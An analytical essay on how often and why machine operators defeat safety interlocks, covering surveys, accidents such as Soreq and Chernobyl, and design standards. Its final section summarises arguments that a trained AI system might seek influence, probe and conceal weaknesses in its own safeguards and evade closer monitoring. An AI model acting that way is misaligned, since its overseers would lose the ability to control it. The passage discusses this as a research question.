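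The experts disagreed widely about how common permanent defeating is. In the appendix published by DGUV, the standard deviation of their answers is 14.5 percentage points, slightly more than the average. Because there were about 900 answers, the average still has a margin of error of only about one point either way. That margin reflects only how precisely the researchers measured expert opinion. If most experts share a mistake, asking another 900 would not correct it.

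The estimates could be too high, because inspectors remember serious accidents better than uneventful visits and people who attend safety courses may come from firms with problems. They could also be too low, because operators hide what they do. The companies' own safety specialists, who probably know their machines best, gave lower estimates of 12% and 20%.

The estimate that a quarter of accidents come from defeating safeguards is easier to check. The insurers recorded about 677,000 machine accidents from 1996 to 2000 but didn't note whether anyone had defeated a safeguard. The researchers expected the relevant cases to be among the 41% that happened while someone was operating or controlling a machine. A quarter of all machine accidents would be about 60% of that group, but the records described the operator as reaching in or coming too close in only 22% of the group. The 60% figure seems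 high, though it is possible because a machine can also catch someone who is standing still.

Another German figure suggests that a quarter is too high for the share of machine accidents caused by defeating safety devices. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020), a Canadian paper about scoring the incentive to defeat a device, cites more than 10,000 accidents and eight deaths from defeating in Germany in 2008. The earlier records imply around 135,000 machine accidents a year, so 10,000 would be about 7%. It would be a quarter only if yearly machine accidents had fallen by about 70% by 2008.

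### A newer survey with a lower number

The insurers ran the survey again between 2020 and 2022. According to DGUV, 839 people answered, most of them safety professionals with more than ten years' experience. Respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27% of machines, permanently on 10% and for particular tasks on 17%.

This figure is lower than the 37% of 2006, but the two are not directly comparable. The older figure is a share of protective devices, while the newer one is a share of machines, which usually have several devices each. If each machine had three devices and operators defeated each one independently a tenth of the time, about 27% of machines would have at least one defeated device. The newer survey also covers many industries, whereas the older one covered only metalworking. For wood and metal firms alone, the new figure is 40% of machines. Still, 57% of respondents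 thought that defeating had become less common over the past decade.

People also chose whether to take part, after seeing the survey at trade fairs, in trade journals or in targeted advertisements. Hofmann (2022) published one such invitation in *Playing Dangerously with Fire*. Hofmann told readers that experts blame defeated devices for around a quarter of accidents at stationary machines, then asked how often they thought such accidents occurred, so anyone who answered after reading the article had already seen an estimate.

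The survey's comparison of firms is more useful than its totals. Respondents at firms where managers at least sometimes tolerated defeating safety devices estimated that 33% of machines were affected, compared with 23% at other firms. They were also about twice as likely to know of an accident caused by defeating a device (37% against 18%). Tolerance probably encourages the practice, but people also learn from accident investigations that a manager knew about it, which would produce some of the same pattern.

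EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022) says this survey also found that defeated devices cause about 10,000 injuries a year. But the published questions covered only whether an accident had ever happened, so the answers can't give a yearly total. The number is close to the one for 2008.

### Surveys in Switzerland, Poland and Britain

The Canadian paper also cites a survey of 300 Swiss companies by the insurer Suva, which found defeated protective devices in half of them. A company counted even if only one of its machines had a defeated device. If every company had 20 machines and operators had defeated a safeguard on 3.4% of them at random, about half the companies would have at least one such machine. The Swiss result is therefore compatible with a much lower rate of defeat than the German figures.

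A Polish team wrote to 500 randomly chosen industrial firms, which is a better starting sample than people recruited on safety courses, but 414 didn't reply and 21 said they had no safeguards. Agata Latała's slides for Riga Stradiņš University give estimates of 9% of devices permanently defeated and 5% temporarily, apparently from only 23 experts and engineers. Firms with many defeated guards have good reason not to answer, so these figures could easily be too low.

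The Polish experts' estimate of how common it is to defeat safety devices was less than half the German experts' estimate, but they blamed the practice for almost the same share of accidents, 23% against 25%. If both groups had based their answers on what they saw in factories, we would expect a bigger difference. They may have been repeating a figure well known in their profession.

The same slides cite a review of about 100 British accident reports by Steve Shaw, an HSE inspector, in which defeating a safety device was the reason for 12.4% of accidents. The figure is useful because it comes from investigated cases, but the sample is small. Twelve cases out of 97 would give 12.4%, with a margin of error from about 7% to 20%. In Operations Engineer's *Safety first*, Shaw says that such incidents always have more than one cause. If 12.4% is a share of all the causes listed rather than of the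 accidents, defeating contributed to more than 12.4% of accidents.

The danger can last long after a device is defeated, as one of Shaw's cases shows. A mixing machine had a flap that a sensor would open or close when a vessel was in place. After the factory introduced vessels that did not fit the sensor, someone defeated it with a metal cover. The machine worked until a supervisor looked through the flap after a clean-down and knocked the cover off, and the flap closed on him.

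### What operators say

The German experts gave 1,605 explanations for why safety devices are defeated, and 43% concerned time: working faster, pressure to perform, or producing more. Only 11% concerned ignorance or underestimating the danger. Operators gave similar answers in the second part of the 2006 study, for which inspectors filled in a detailed questionnaire whenever they found a machine with a defeated safety device on a routine visit or someone showed them one. The inspectors collected 202 cases and could often ask the operator what the benefit of defeating the device was.

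About a quarter of operators said the work went faster without the safeguard. Others needed to see the workpiece, clear faults or set up the machine, and 9% said the job could not be done any other way. Some of them seem to have been right, since 30 to 40% of the machines on which people had defeated a safeguard for automatic running or set-up offered no safe alternative.

Defeating the safety devices was also easy. It took about 12 minutes on average, and three quarters of cases needed no special tool or key. In 19 cases the manufacturer's service staff had shown how to do it, and in ten the machine came with what was needed to do it. Most of the machines with a known date were built in 1995 or later, so old equipment doesn't explain the problem.

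In 69% of cases where people had defeated a device for one task, they left it defeated when the machine went back to automatic running. A designer who assumes that operators will defeat a guard only during set-up could therefore badly overestimate the protection that remains. About 5% of operators did not know that they were working on a machine with a defeated safety device.

More than 80% of operators did not feel unsafe. On a scale from 1 to 6, they rated the added hazard at 2.5 on average, while inspectors and safety specialists rated it at 4.2. The German researchers suggest that after a thousand uneventful days, people conclude that nothing ever happens. That is plausible, but the two groups may have understood the question differently. On the form, 1 meant no injury or a very slight one and 6 meant death or permanent disability, which are levels of severity. Inspectors may have rated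 the worst injury the machine could cause, while operators rated how likely any injury was.

HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* describes a small British study of computer-controlled machine tools. Managers, supervisors and operators all said that defeating interlocks was the norm, although the HSE warns that the results may not apply to the whole industry. According to *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* (2013), the most common method was to put a dummy key in the switch. Some interviewees thought the guards were there mainly to protect the manufacturer legally.

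Procter's *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks* gives more reasons why operators defeat them. Metal chips scratched the clear panels until people could not see through them, and large workpieces did not fit behind the guard. Procter's company makes guards, so he has an interest in concluding that better ones would help, but the German operators also complained about visibility.

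Experienced operators also told the researchers that they could work safely with the guard open because they kept their distance and ran the machine slowly. This is risk compensation in reverse, like Henderson slowing down when his daughter undid her seat belt. This extra care may well reduce the danger, but keeping their distance does not protect operators if a hand slips.

### The seat-belt starter interlock

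In the mid-1970s, American drivers had to choose, as machine operators do, whether to comply with a safety interlock or defeat it. A federal rule required cars built from August 1973 to have either automatic protection, such as airbags, or an interlock that stopped the engine from starting until everyone in the front had buckled up. Nearly all carmakers chose the interlock because it was cheaper.

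The interlock had sensors in the front seats and belts. It also checked the order of events, so drivers could not defeat it by leaving the belt permanently fastened behind the seat. They could still buckle up to start the engine and then undo the belt, or have someone disconnect the wiring. A dog or a heavy bag of groceries on the passenger seat could also prevent the car from starting, even when the driver had done nothing wrong.

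Owners complained to Congress. In October 1974, little more than a year after the first of these cars came out, Congress banned the government from requiring starter interlocks, or belt buzzers that sounded for more than eight seconds. The first state law requiring people to wear seat belts came ten years later.

The interlock had worked fairly well, judged by belt use. Leon Robertson, one of Peltzman's critics, found about 59% of drivers belted in 1974 cars, compared with 28% in 1973 cars that had only a light and a buzzer. If these figures are typical, then of every 72 drivers who would otherwise have gone unbelted, 31 wore a belt and 41 got round the device. If belts prevent 45% of deaths and all drivers crash equally often, this rise in belt use should cut drivers' deaths by about 16%. That is a larger reduction than Anderson and colleagues estimated for primary belt laws.

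Evasion therefore eliminated more than half of the interlock's potential benefit, and after the repeal future cars got none of it. Anyone estimating how much of a safety margin will survive has to consider whether the people who put up with a device will vote to remove it. Factory operators usually can't do that, but drivers could, and many who complained would have worn a belt anyway.

### Two irradiators

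Defeating safety devices has had much worse results in plants that sterilise medical products with radiation. These plants carry boxes past a rack of intensely radioactive cobalt-60. When not in use, the rack sits at the bottom of a deep pool, where the water absorbs the radiation. The door has to stay locked while the rack is up, because an unprotected person in the room can receive a fatal dose within minutes.

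#### San Salvador, 1989

At 2 a.m. on 5 February 1989, the radiation source rack jammed on its way down at a plant in Soyapango, near San Salvador. Melara (2019), in *Analysis of the Radiation Accident in El Salvador*, writes that the technician in charge entered the irradiation room with two colleagues from another department to free the rack by hand, breaking safety procedures that were already few and inadequate.

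Several safeguards should have stopped them. *Industrial Irradiators*, a poster from the International Atomic Energy Agency, describes a closely matching accident. It lists a door lock and warning lights controlled by a radiation monitor inside the room, and an interlock that ends the irradiation if someone opens the door. But the plant had removed the interlocks that relied on the monitor, and a person could open the door with a knife.

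Removing the monitor disabled both the lock and the warning lights, which depended on it. An assessor who counted the lock and the lights as separate layers of protection would have counted the same monitor twice. The only remaining protection was the judgement of a technician who wanted to restart production in the middle of the night.

All three men developed acute radiation sickness. IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in San Salvador* reports that two of them needed amputations because of serious injuries to their legs and feet. The man with the highest dose died six and a half months later, from lung damage complicated by an injury during treatment. The plant resumed operating with a damaged rack, and according to Melara, a second event involved four more workers.

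#### Soreq, 1990

Sixteen months later, on 21 June 1990, a similar accident happened at Soreq in Israel. Jammed boxes kept the rack from going down, but an indicator on the control panel showed that it was in the pool. This time the radiation monitor was working and sounded an alarm, so the operator had to decide whether the indicator or the alarm was correct.

The operator believed the indicator, so he disconnected the monitor to silence the alarm, unlocked the door and went in to clear the boxes. He died about five weeks later. The IAEA's *The Radiological Accident in Soreq* (1993) estimates that he received a whole-body dose of 10 to 20 gray. A dose of roughly 4 gray kills half of the people who get no treatment.

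The IAEA accurately attributes the Soreq accident, like earlier ones at similar plants, to people breaking operating procedures, but that doesn't explain why a competent operator would walk into a lethal room. He had a false reading that showed the room was safe, as he hoped, and he could switch off the device that showed otherwise. If the door had stayed locked until both instruments showed the room was safe, he would have had to call for help.

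### Chernobyl and its two explanations

The explosion of reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 is the best-known case of defeated safeguards and the one whose official explanation changed most. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an IAEA advisory group, published its first report (INSAG-1) in September 1986, soon after Soviet officials had presented their version in Vienna, and a revision (INSAG-7) in 1992.

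The operators were testing whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until the diesel generators started. They planned to run the test at 700 to 1,000 megawatts of heat, but the power fell to about 30. They had to pull out most of the control rods to bring it back up to only 200. They started the test at 1:23 a.m. and pressed the emergency shutdown button 36 seconds later. The power then surged and destroyed the reactor.

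The two reports treat the main safeguards very differently:

| Safeguard | What the operators did, and why | View in 1986 | View in 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency core cooling | Switched it off, as the test plan required | A serious violation | A sign of poor attitudes to safety, but it did not affect the accident |
| Automatic shutdown when both turbines stop | Blocked it, so that they could repeat the test | It would have saved the reactor | The rules allowed them to block it at low power, and it might only have started the surge sooner |
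| Minimum reserve of control rods in the core | Went far below the limit, to keep the power up | A serious violation | Still a violation, but nobody had explained why the limit mattered so much |
| Emergency shutdown button | Pressed it | It acted too slowly to stop the surge | It probably started or worsened the surge |

The last row affects how to read the others, because the shutdown system could itself speed up the reaction. The control rods had graphite sections below the part that absorbs neutrons. When a rod came down from its highest position, the graphite first pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite, so the reaction there briefly increased. With nearly all the rods pulled out, pressing the shutdown button did this across much of the core at once. Soviet specialists had seen the effect at another plant in 1983 but had not corrected it.

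The reactor was also dangerous because the reaction sped up when cooling water turned to steam, which made more steam. This effect was particularly strong at low power. The 1986 report acknowledged it, but presented the design mainly as having worsened the operators' errors. The revision put much more weight on the design, and on the organisations that had failed to fix it or to warn the operators.

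The limit on control rods was essential to safety, yet no device enforced it. The operators had to get the figure from a computer some distance from the control desk, and they understood the limit as a way to keep the power evenly spread. They could hardly have known that going below it might make the shutdown button dangerous to use. The designers had relied on this written rule to protect against a fault in the reactor, but hadn't told the operators that this was its purpose.

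INSAG-7 still faulted the operators for continuing a test in conditions nobody had planned for and for breaking the limit. But it found no deliberately disabled safeguard that would clearly have prevented the explosion. INSAG-7 is more convincing than the first account because it explains why the surge followed the shutdown, and because the first account relied on officials whose government had designed the reactor.

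### What accident reports leave out

We know about these three accidents only because they ended badly, so they make defeating a safety device look almost certain to cause harm. Nobody writes a report when an operator props a guard open and goes home unharmed. PAHO's *The Radiological Accident in San Salvador* notes that people generally use such radiation sources safely, although they have circumvented the controls at times.

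A British prosecution suggests how much goes unrecorded. *Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings* describes a machinist who was clearing metal chips with a stick when his hand slipped and the cutter almost severed his finger. The HSE found that someone had disabled the interlock at least two years earlier. If the machine ran 250 days a year, it had run for about 500 days with the interlock disabled. Even this case exaggerates the danger, because inspectors don't investigate machines that ran for two years without an interlock and hurt nobody.

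The 202 German machines are a better guide, because the inspectors started with defeated safeguards and then asked about accidents. They learned of 27 accidents and 13 near misses, so most of the machines had no known incident. The researchers warn that defeating the safeguards did not necessarily cause all 40 incidents. They had no comparison group of similar machines with working safeguards, so we can't tell how much defeating them raised the risk.

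Knowing what share of accidents involves a defeated device doesn't tell us this either, unless we also know how much of the time people work with one. If a share *d* of machine time has a defeated safeguard, and a share *s* of accidents happens during it, the risk relative to the rest of the time is

[*s*/(1 − *s*)] × [(1 − *d*)/*d*].

The table applies this to the German estimate that defeating is behind 25% of accidents and to the British 12.4%:

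| Share of machine time with a defeated safeguard | Relative risk if 25% of accidents involve one | Relative risk if 12.4% do |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 33 | 14 |
| 5% | 6.3 | 2.7 |
| 14% | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 37% | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The German experts' answers fall between the last two rows, because the devices they called temporarily defeated were defeated only part of the time. Taken literally, their estimates imply that the effect of defeating a safeguard lies somewhere between doubling the risk and cutting it by about 40%. That is hard to believe of devices meant to prevent most injuries. The experts may have overestimated how common defeating is. Many machine accidents also have nothing to do with guards, and some operators are more careful without one.

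Accident investigations can overcount or undercount injuries caused by defeated safety devices. A dummy key in a switch is easy to photograph and blame, even if the guard would not have prevented that injury, but a colleague can also remove the key before investigators arrive. Accident files are therefore an unreliable measure of how often operators defeat safety devices. They also overstate how often doing so leads to harm, because they leave out nearly all the times when nothing happened.

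Operators who defeat safety devices usually see nothing go wrong, so they can underestimate the risk. Suppose that reaching past an open guard causes a serious injury once in 2,000 times. Someone who has done it 1,000 times has a 61% chance of having avoided serious injury, and if so, may reasonably think the inspector is exaggerating. But for someone who does it 200 times a year for 40 years, the chance of at least one serious injury is 98%.

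## Designing safeguards that people have little reason to defeat

Operators who have reached past an open guard hundreds of times without injury are unlikely to stop just because someone tells them it is dangerous. Designers can more easily change what operators gain by doing it. Tomei (2012), in *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, writes that he has at least twice had to review machines made unusable by their own protective devices. The operator of such a machine can only defeat the device or stop working.

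### Six steps, in order

The advice from insurers, engineers and standards bodies comes down to this procedure:

1. List every task that people do on the machine, including cleaning, setting up, clearing jams, finding faults and repair.
2. For each task, ask whether someone can do it with the safeguard working.
3. If they can, compare the time and effort it takes with what it would take if they defeated the safeguard.
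4. Remove the reason for defeating it, by changing the machine, the safeguard or the way the machine can run.
5. Only then make defeating harder.
6. Check the machine in use, and start again when the work changes.

A designer who lists only the tasks of normal production will miss those for which people most often defeat safeguards. In the survey by DGUV, 63% of respondents named fault-finding and clearing faults among these tasks, and about half named setting up and repair. Because the people who do these jobs know them best, Otto (2019), in *Preventing the defeating of protective devices*, a checklist for the German accident insurers, asks buyers to involve operators, setters and maintenance staff in specifying a new machine.

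Step 4 comes before step 5 because operators need to defeat a device only once to benefit every day. Suppose defeating a switch takes 12 minutes, the average in the German study of 2006, and saves 3 minutes each time someone sets up the machine. The operator recovers the time spent after four set-ups. With a tougher switch that takes an hour to defeat, the operator recovers the time after 20 set-ups, which may be only a week's work. If the designer instead keeps the old switch but cuts the saving to 15 seconds, recovering the time takes 48 set-ups, and if the designer removes the saving entirely, the operator never recovers it.

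A tougher switch prevents only the kinds of defeat its designer thought of. ISO (2007), an amendment to an earlier interlock standard, already recommended removing the foreseeable reason for defeating a switch and noted that this can prevent any kind of defeat.

### What the standards ask of designers

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 12100, which covers machine safety in general, and ISO 14119, which covers interlocks on guards.

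Under ISO 12100, designers should plan for "reasonably foreseeable misuse". ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of the 2010 edition, defines this as use that the designer did not intend but that can result from "readily predictable human behaviour". For example, a designer can predict that people cleaning a printing machine will want the rollers to turn while they wipe them. To reduce the risk, designers should first try to remove the hazard, then add safeguards. Instructions and warnings, such as telling operators not to wipe moving rollers, come last, for the risk that remains.

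ISO 14119, *Safety of machinery* (2024), which replaced the 2013 edition, counts as defeating any reasonably foreseeable action by hand or with readily available objects. These include screwdrivers, pliers, coins, adhesive tape, wire and spare keys that nobody controls. A designer therefore can't dismiss a method of defeating a switch just because it requires a spanner.

The main changes from the 2013 edition concern hardware. The new edition adds rules for trapped-key systems, test procedures for locks, and a method for finding faults that go unnoticed when several switches share a circuit. It also sets out how to safeguard gates that a person can walk through, according to Pilz's *New edition of ISO 14119 describes the state of the art* (2025). The clause on defeating is now headed "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", whereas the 2013 heading referred to minimising the possibilities.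 The text may focus less on motivation than the new heading suggests. While the revision was in progress, Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)* reported that the emphasis was still on additional measures to prevent defeat.

The method for scoring the incentive to defeat an interlock has moved from Annex H to Annex G. It remains guidance, so a designer can follow the standard without using it. ISO doesn't list the method among the main changes, so the 2013 version is probably still a good guide to how it works.

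### Scoring the incentive

The scoring method came from the German insurers' research institute, according to DGUV's *MaSeM*, which describes a free web version. Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster by a maker of safety switches, reproduces the table. Each row is a task, and the first columns record which operating modes the machine has for it and whether someone can do it without defeating the safeguard. The designer then scores 11 possible benefits of defeating the safeguard as none (0), minor (+) or substantial (++). The benefits include speed, convenience, precision, visibility, less walking and fewer interruptions.

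The table can show that the design is sound, that the designer has to change it, or that defeating the safeguard would bring some benefits. In the last case, the designer should look for a more practical safeguard. Tomei adds that several small benefits can add up to a strong incentive and suggests setting a limit for the total as well as for each score.

The table has no column for how often people do a task, which is a serious omission. Saving only 20 seconds on a task adds up to about 17 minutes a day for someone who does it 50 times. The scores also depend on who fills in the table, and DGUV says that only people familiar with operating the machine should do so.

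### A milling machine, before and after

In this example, a milling machine has an interlocked door and only an automatic mode, so nothing moves when the door is open. The scores below are illustrative and omit benefits that score zero.

| Task | Automatic mode only | With a slow-speed setting mode |
|---|---|---|
| Setting up a tool | Impossible without defeating the interlock: visibility ++, precision ++ | Possible: faster + |
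| Finding a fault | Impossible without defeating the interlock: visibility ++, fewer interruptions + | Possible: faster + |
| Clearing metal chips | Possible: fewer interruptions ++, faster + | No change |
| Changing the workpiece | Possible: faster + | No change |
| Machining | Possible: visibility + | No change |
| Cleaning | Possible: easier + | No change |

The first two rows require a design change whatever the other scores are. A setter has to watch the tool approach the workpiece, and the machine doesn't allow this. If the designer had fitted a switch that was harder to defeat, setters would still have needed to bypass it.

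The new mode lets the machine move with the door open, but only under the conditions in Otto's checklist. The automatic program is off, speed or power is reduced if possible, and the operator has to hold down an enabling switch while moving the machine in small steps or with an electronic handwheel. If the operator lets go of the switch, the machine stops. Setting up at full speed with a defeated interlock would still be quicker, so operators keep some incentive to defeat it. That incentive grows if the designer makes the slow speed slower than safety requires.

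The setting mode doesn't help with the chips, because they build up during cutting at full speed. The chip-clearing row therefore still shows a substantial benefit from defeating the interlock, and the British machinist with the disabled interlock almost lost a finger while clearing chips. The designer might add coolant jets or a conveyor to carry the chips away, or let the door unlock sooner after the spindle stops. A better window would deal with the machining row.

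### A longer list of reasons, tried in four factories

The ISO table covers what a designer can know, but managers, deadlines and habits also vary between factories. Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah developed a version for machines already in use, which lists 72 possible reasons for defeating a safeguard in five groups: ergonomics, productivity, the machine and its safeguards, behaviour, and company climate. The user marks which reasons apply and how strong they are, and the tool rates the probability of defeating as low, moderate, significant or high.

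*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* reports a practical test. Five safety practitioners in four Quebec companies applied the tool to 37 activities on 18 machines, then answered six yes-or-no questions about it. On average, 82% of the answers were favourable. The researchers clarified some of the reasons and rotated the form so that people could read it without tilting their heads.

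The 82% measures whether users liked the tool, and they could like it even if its ratings were wrong. The published results suggest a problem with those ratings, because the form asks whether people already bypass the safeguard, and a yes always led to a rating of significant or high and a no to moderate or low. One light curtain had 40 reasons marked against it but rated only moderate because nobody was bypassing it, while fixed guards on another company's coating machine rated significant with two. The tool can help a factory organise what it knows, but the test doesn't show that it can predict which safeguard people will defeat next.

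The list of reasons is more informative. One reason is that people have to remove the safeguard to do the job because the machine has no specific operating mode for it. The practitioners marked this reason for 17 of the 20 activities in which people bypassed a safeguard, but for only 5 of the 17 in which they did not. This supports putting operating modes before tougher switches but does not prove the case, because the practitioners already knew which safeguards people bypassed when they marked the reasons. They also chose the machines, so the figure of 20 out of 37 is weak evidence of how common bypassing is.

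### Removing the hazard or the nuisance

Removing a hazard leaves no safeguard to defeat. A designer can move an adjustment screw outside the danger zone, or fit a probe that finds the zero position so nobody has to lean in and look. These changes are cheapest at the design stage and can be expensive or impossible later. They can also create new tasks. For example, an automatic loader keeps hands away from a press, but someone has to clear the loader when it jams.

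Operators have little reason to defeat protection they rarely notice, and by Hedlund's conditions such protection should also cause little risk compensation. In the DGUV survey, 15% of respondents said that people frequently or permanently defeat devices such as light barriers, which stop a machine when something breaks a beam, compared with 32% for fixed guards and 45% for movable ones. DGUV thinks people defeat light barriers and similar devices less often because they get in the way less, which is plausible. But a light barrier can't stop flying chips, so it could not replace the door on the milling machine. It also gets in the way when people have to reach through it to do their job. Workers at one of the Quebec companies bypassed a light curtain so they could wrap bags in plastic.

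### Making defeating harder

Some incentive to defeat a safeguard usually remains after step 4. Otto's checklist warns that over a machine's life of 20 years or more, even a very minor obstruction may eventually lead someone to do so.

Many interlocks have a switch on the frame and an actuator on the door, such as a metal tongue or a magnet. The simplest way to defeat this kind of interlock is to put a spare actuator in the switch and leave the door open. A coded switch works only with certain actuators. ISO calls coding low-level if there are up to 9 variations, medium-level from 10 to 1,000, and high-level above that. With high-level coding, a spare from another machine almost certainly won't work.

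The operator can still unscrew the matching actuator from the door, so Pilz's poster requires permanent attachment, for instance by welding or bonding, even for highly coded switches. Switches with less coding also need a hidden or out-of-reach position, or electronic monitoring of the actuator's identity. Repairing a bent door or replacing a broken actuator is then harder, because the factory can't simply fit a spare from stock. Keeping a matching spare solves that problem but gives operators an easy way to defeat the switch, so under Otto's checklist, companies should lock spares away or destroy them.

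A coded switch detects only that the door is closed, so trapped-key systems address the risk that someone is still inside. In a simple version, the operator turns a key to shut off the power, which frees the key to open the gate. The gate then releases a second key, which the operator carries inside. The first key stays trapped until the second is returned, so nobody can restart the machine in the meantime. The extra walking at every entry can give operators a reason to bypass the system, since less walking is one of the 11 benefits in the scoring table. An uncontrolled master key also defeats the whole system.

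The machine's controller can also detect signs that someone has defeated a safeguard. KANBrief (2012), a German newsletter on safety standards, recommends plausibility tests. For example, if a milling machine has finished 50 workpieces but the door switch has not registered a single opening, someone has probably defeated the switch. In the DGUV survey, 72% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, including controllers that detect defeating, as a particularly useful measure. That was the highest share for any measure, but it reflects opinions about what should work. A test that stops production by mistake also gives operators a new reason to get round it.

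None of these measures makes defeating impossible, as the drivers who got round the seat-belt starter interlock showed.

### Authorised bypasses and bonuses

Some repairs require even a well-designed machine to move with its guard off. Safety bodies disagree about whether a company should ever authorise this. Otto's checklist prohibits disabling a protective device, even in exceptional cases, and requires a special operating mode for work in the danger zone. Ok Tedi's *Rotating equipment struck from rotating equipment checklist*, from a mine in Papua New Guinea, allows people to remove or bypass a safeguard under a permit to work, which is a written authorisation for one job.

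A special mode is better where the manufacturer can provide one, because protection continues during the job. But old machines may not have one, and a flat ban can push people into bypassing in secret. A permit with a named person, a reason, an automatic time limit and a log at least ensures that the bypass ends. In the German study, people left devices defeated after a task 69% of the time. If that happened as often after a one-hour repair at the start of an eight-hour shift, and the bypass then lasted until the shift ended, the machine would run unprotected for an average of 5.8 hours per repair. A bypass that expired after an hour would cut that by 83%.

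The log also helps the designer. If it shows 40 bypasses for the same adjustment in a year, the machine needs a mode for that adjustment. A slow permit procedure, however, gives operators a reason to avoid it, and approving every request makes bypassing routine.

Bonuses for accident-free work give operators little reason to stop defeating safeguards, even though the ILO Encyclopaedia reports good results from safety incentives in general. If an operator reaches past an open guard 200 times a year and the chance of serious injury is 1 in 2,000 each time, the chance of losing the bonus in any one year is about 10%. With a €500 bonus, the expected loss is 24 cents each time, while the 3 minutes saved are worth €1 to someone on piece rates who earns €20 an hour. Paying operators instead to report tasks that the safeguard obstructs would give the company information it can use, though they might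 report trivial ones.

### Drift towards the boundary

Safeguards that suit the work when a machine is new may not suit it ten years later, and people may gradually stop using them. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen explained this in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997) by picturing work as movement within a space with three boundaries. The company fails financially past the first, the workload becomes unacceptable past the second, and people lose control of the work past the third, where accidents can happen.

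Within this space people keep trying small changes in how they work, which Rasmussen compares to the random movement of gas molecules. Managers push for lower costs, and workers look for ways to save effort. Both pressures move work away from the first two boundaries and towards the third. This drift doesn't require anyone to feel safer, so it can use up a safety margin without risk compensation.

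His main example is the ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in Belgium in 1987. Decisions about the ship's design, loads, passenger numbers, harbour and timetable had each made sense to the people who took them. None of them could see how much the others had already reduced the safety margin.

Multiple layers of protection make drift harder to notice. Imagine a hazard that arises ten times a year and three independent safeguards, each of which stops nine accidents out of ten:

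| Safeguards still working | Average time between accidents |
|---|---|
| Three | 100 years |
| Two | 10 years |
| One | 1 year |

When someone defeats the first safeguard, the risk rises tenfold, but nine years out of ten still pass without an accident. A manager who watches only the accident rate will probably not notice the problem until someone has defeated a second safeguard. Inspectors therefore need to check each safeguard separately and count the defeated ones. The DGUV expert Stefan Otto, quoted in EUROGIP's *Germany handling of machine safety devices in question*, calls superiors "the best protection" until every workplace has devices that are easy to use and hard to defeat. His checklist covers whether superiors check regularly and whether workers know whom to tell when they can't do a job safely.

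Rasmussen doubts that wider margins last, because people adapt to them. Safety campaigns can counter drift, but only while they continue. He prefers to make the boundary visible and let people practise working near it. Operators need to know about a limit that they can cross themselves, as the control-rod limit at Chernobyl showed. The advice to use protection that people don't notice still applies to things like a beam inside a car door, which operators don't need to know about.

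The account fits many disasters, but Rasmussen drew it largely from investigations of disasters, which leave out factories that drifted for a while and then corrected themselves. He also lists Chernobyl among accidents caused by cost pressure in "an aggressive, competitive environment", a description that fits a Soviet power station poorly. *Modeling Rasmussen’s Dynamic Modeling Problem* reproduced the drift in a computer simulation. The simulation shows that his assumptions lead to the behaviour he described, but it can't show how often real workplaces drift, because the researchers built those assumptions into the model.

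### Whether these measures reduce defeating

None of these standards, checklists and surveys compares how often people defeated safeguards before and after a design change. Haghighi and colleagues found no indication that anyone had tested the three earlier tools they reviewed, including the one in ISO 14119. Their own test ended when the practitioners returned their questionnaires, so they did not learn whether the factories changed anything or whether bypassing fell.

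The indirect evidence is mixed. Most respondents in the DGUV survey thought that defeating safeguards had become less common over ten years. Standards paid more attention to the problem during that time, but machines and inspections also changed. In the German study of 2006, about half the machines with bypassed safeguards carried the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European requirements. That was before the scoring method was added to the standard, but it shows that a buyer can't rely on the mark alone.

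The case for first removing people's reason to defeat a safeguard is therefore mostly inferred from what operators say and from which tasks lead them to do it. The inference is strong for jobs that are impossible with the safeguard working, but weaker for jobs that are only slower, because nobody has measured how small the time saving has to be before people stop bothering.

An insurer could test setting modes without much difficulty by picking machines that lack one, adding one to a random half, and having inspectors make unannounced visits for a year. If people defeat safeguards on 30% of the unchanged machines and the new mode halves that, about 120 machines in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

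## Whether this experience carries over to AI systems

Engineers have made cars and factories safer even though drivers and machine operators pursue their own ends. Some researchers conclude that the same methods can handle AI systems. Others think this record provides little evidence about a system that can look for weaknesses in its own safeguards. The dispute matters in practice because companies now use AI agents, programs that plan and act with little human direction, to write software and run commands on real computers.

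### A bridge that looks for its own weak points

Most engineering experience comes from materials that do not search for gaps in a design. Suppose a structure has 100 places where something could be wrong, each with a 1% chance of a flaw. A load that falls on one place at random meets a flaw 1% of the time. A system that can try all 100 places finds at least one flaw 63% of the time. If the designer cuts the chance of a flaw at each place to 0.1%, the system still finds one nearly 10% of the time.

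*Useful Does Not Mean Secure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds on AI researcher Stuart Russell's remark that making bridges stay up is simply part of bridge building. It compares an AI system built not quite well enough to a bridge that may "actively seek out security vulnerabilities" and hide them until it can bring itself down.

The post's account of how this could happen comes from Paul Christiano, another AI researcher. Training keeps whatever behaviour scores well. A system that wanted influence would also score well, because doing its job is a good way to gain influence. People can weed out such systems only while they understand more than the systems do. Watching more closely may not be enough, just as prisoners digging a tunnel in one office block can dig in another if staff start watching the first.

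On this view, the partial offsets found among drivers are not reassuring about AI systems. Drivers stop trading away safety at some point because they don't want to crash, but an AI system might have no such reason to stop. The argument is weakest on how often training would produce such a system, which Christiano writes that he does not know.

### The reply from system safety

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject the idea that AI is so new that safety must be reinvented for it. They draw on system safety, a discipline that looks for hazards in the whole arrangement of machines, operators, managers and incentives, and has never assumed that components are passive. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) also recommends system safety for AI. Kroll and colleagues quote advice from 1915 that if safety depends on something the operator does, the machine should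 make it "mechanically necessary" before work can continue. Interlocks, which exist because people skip steps, follow this principle.

*The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) likewise argues that AI safety will come mainly from governing the people and institutions that build and use AI, as with other hazardous technologies. It describes safeguards inside the model as necessary but not sufficient.

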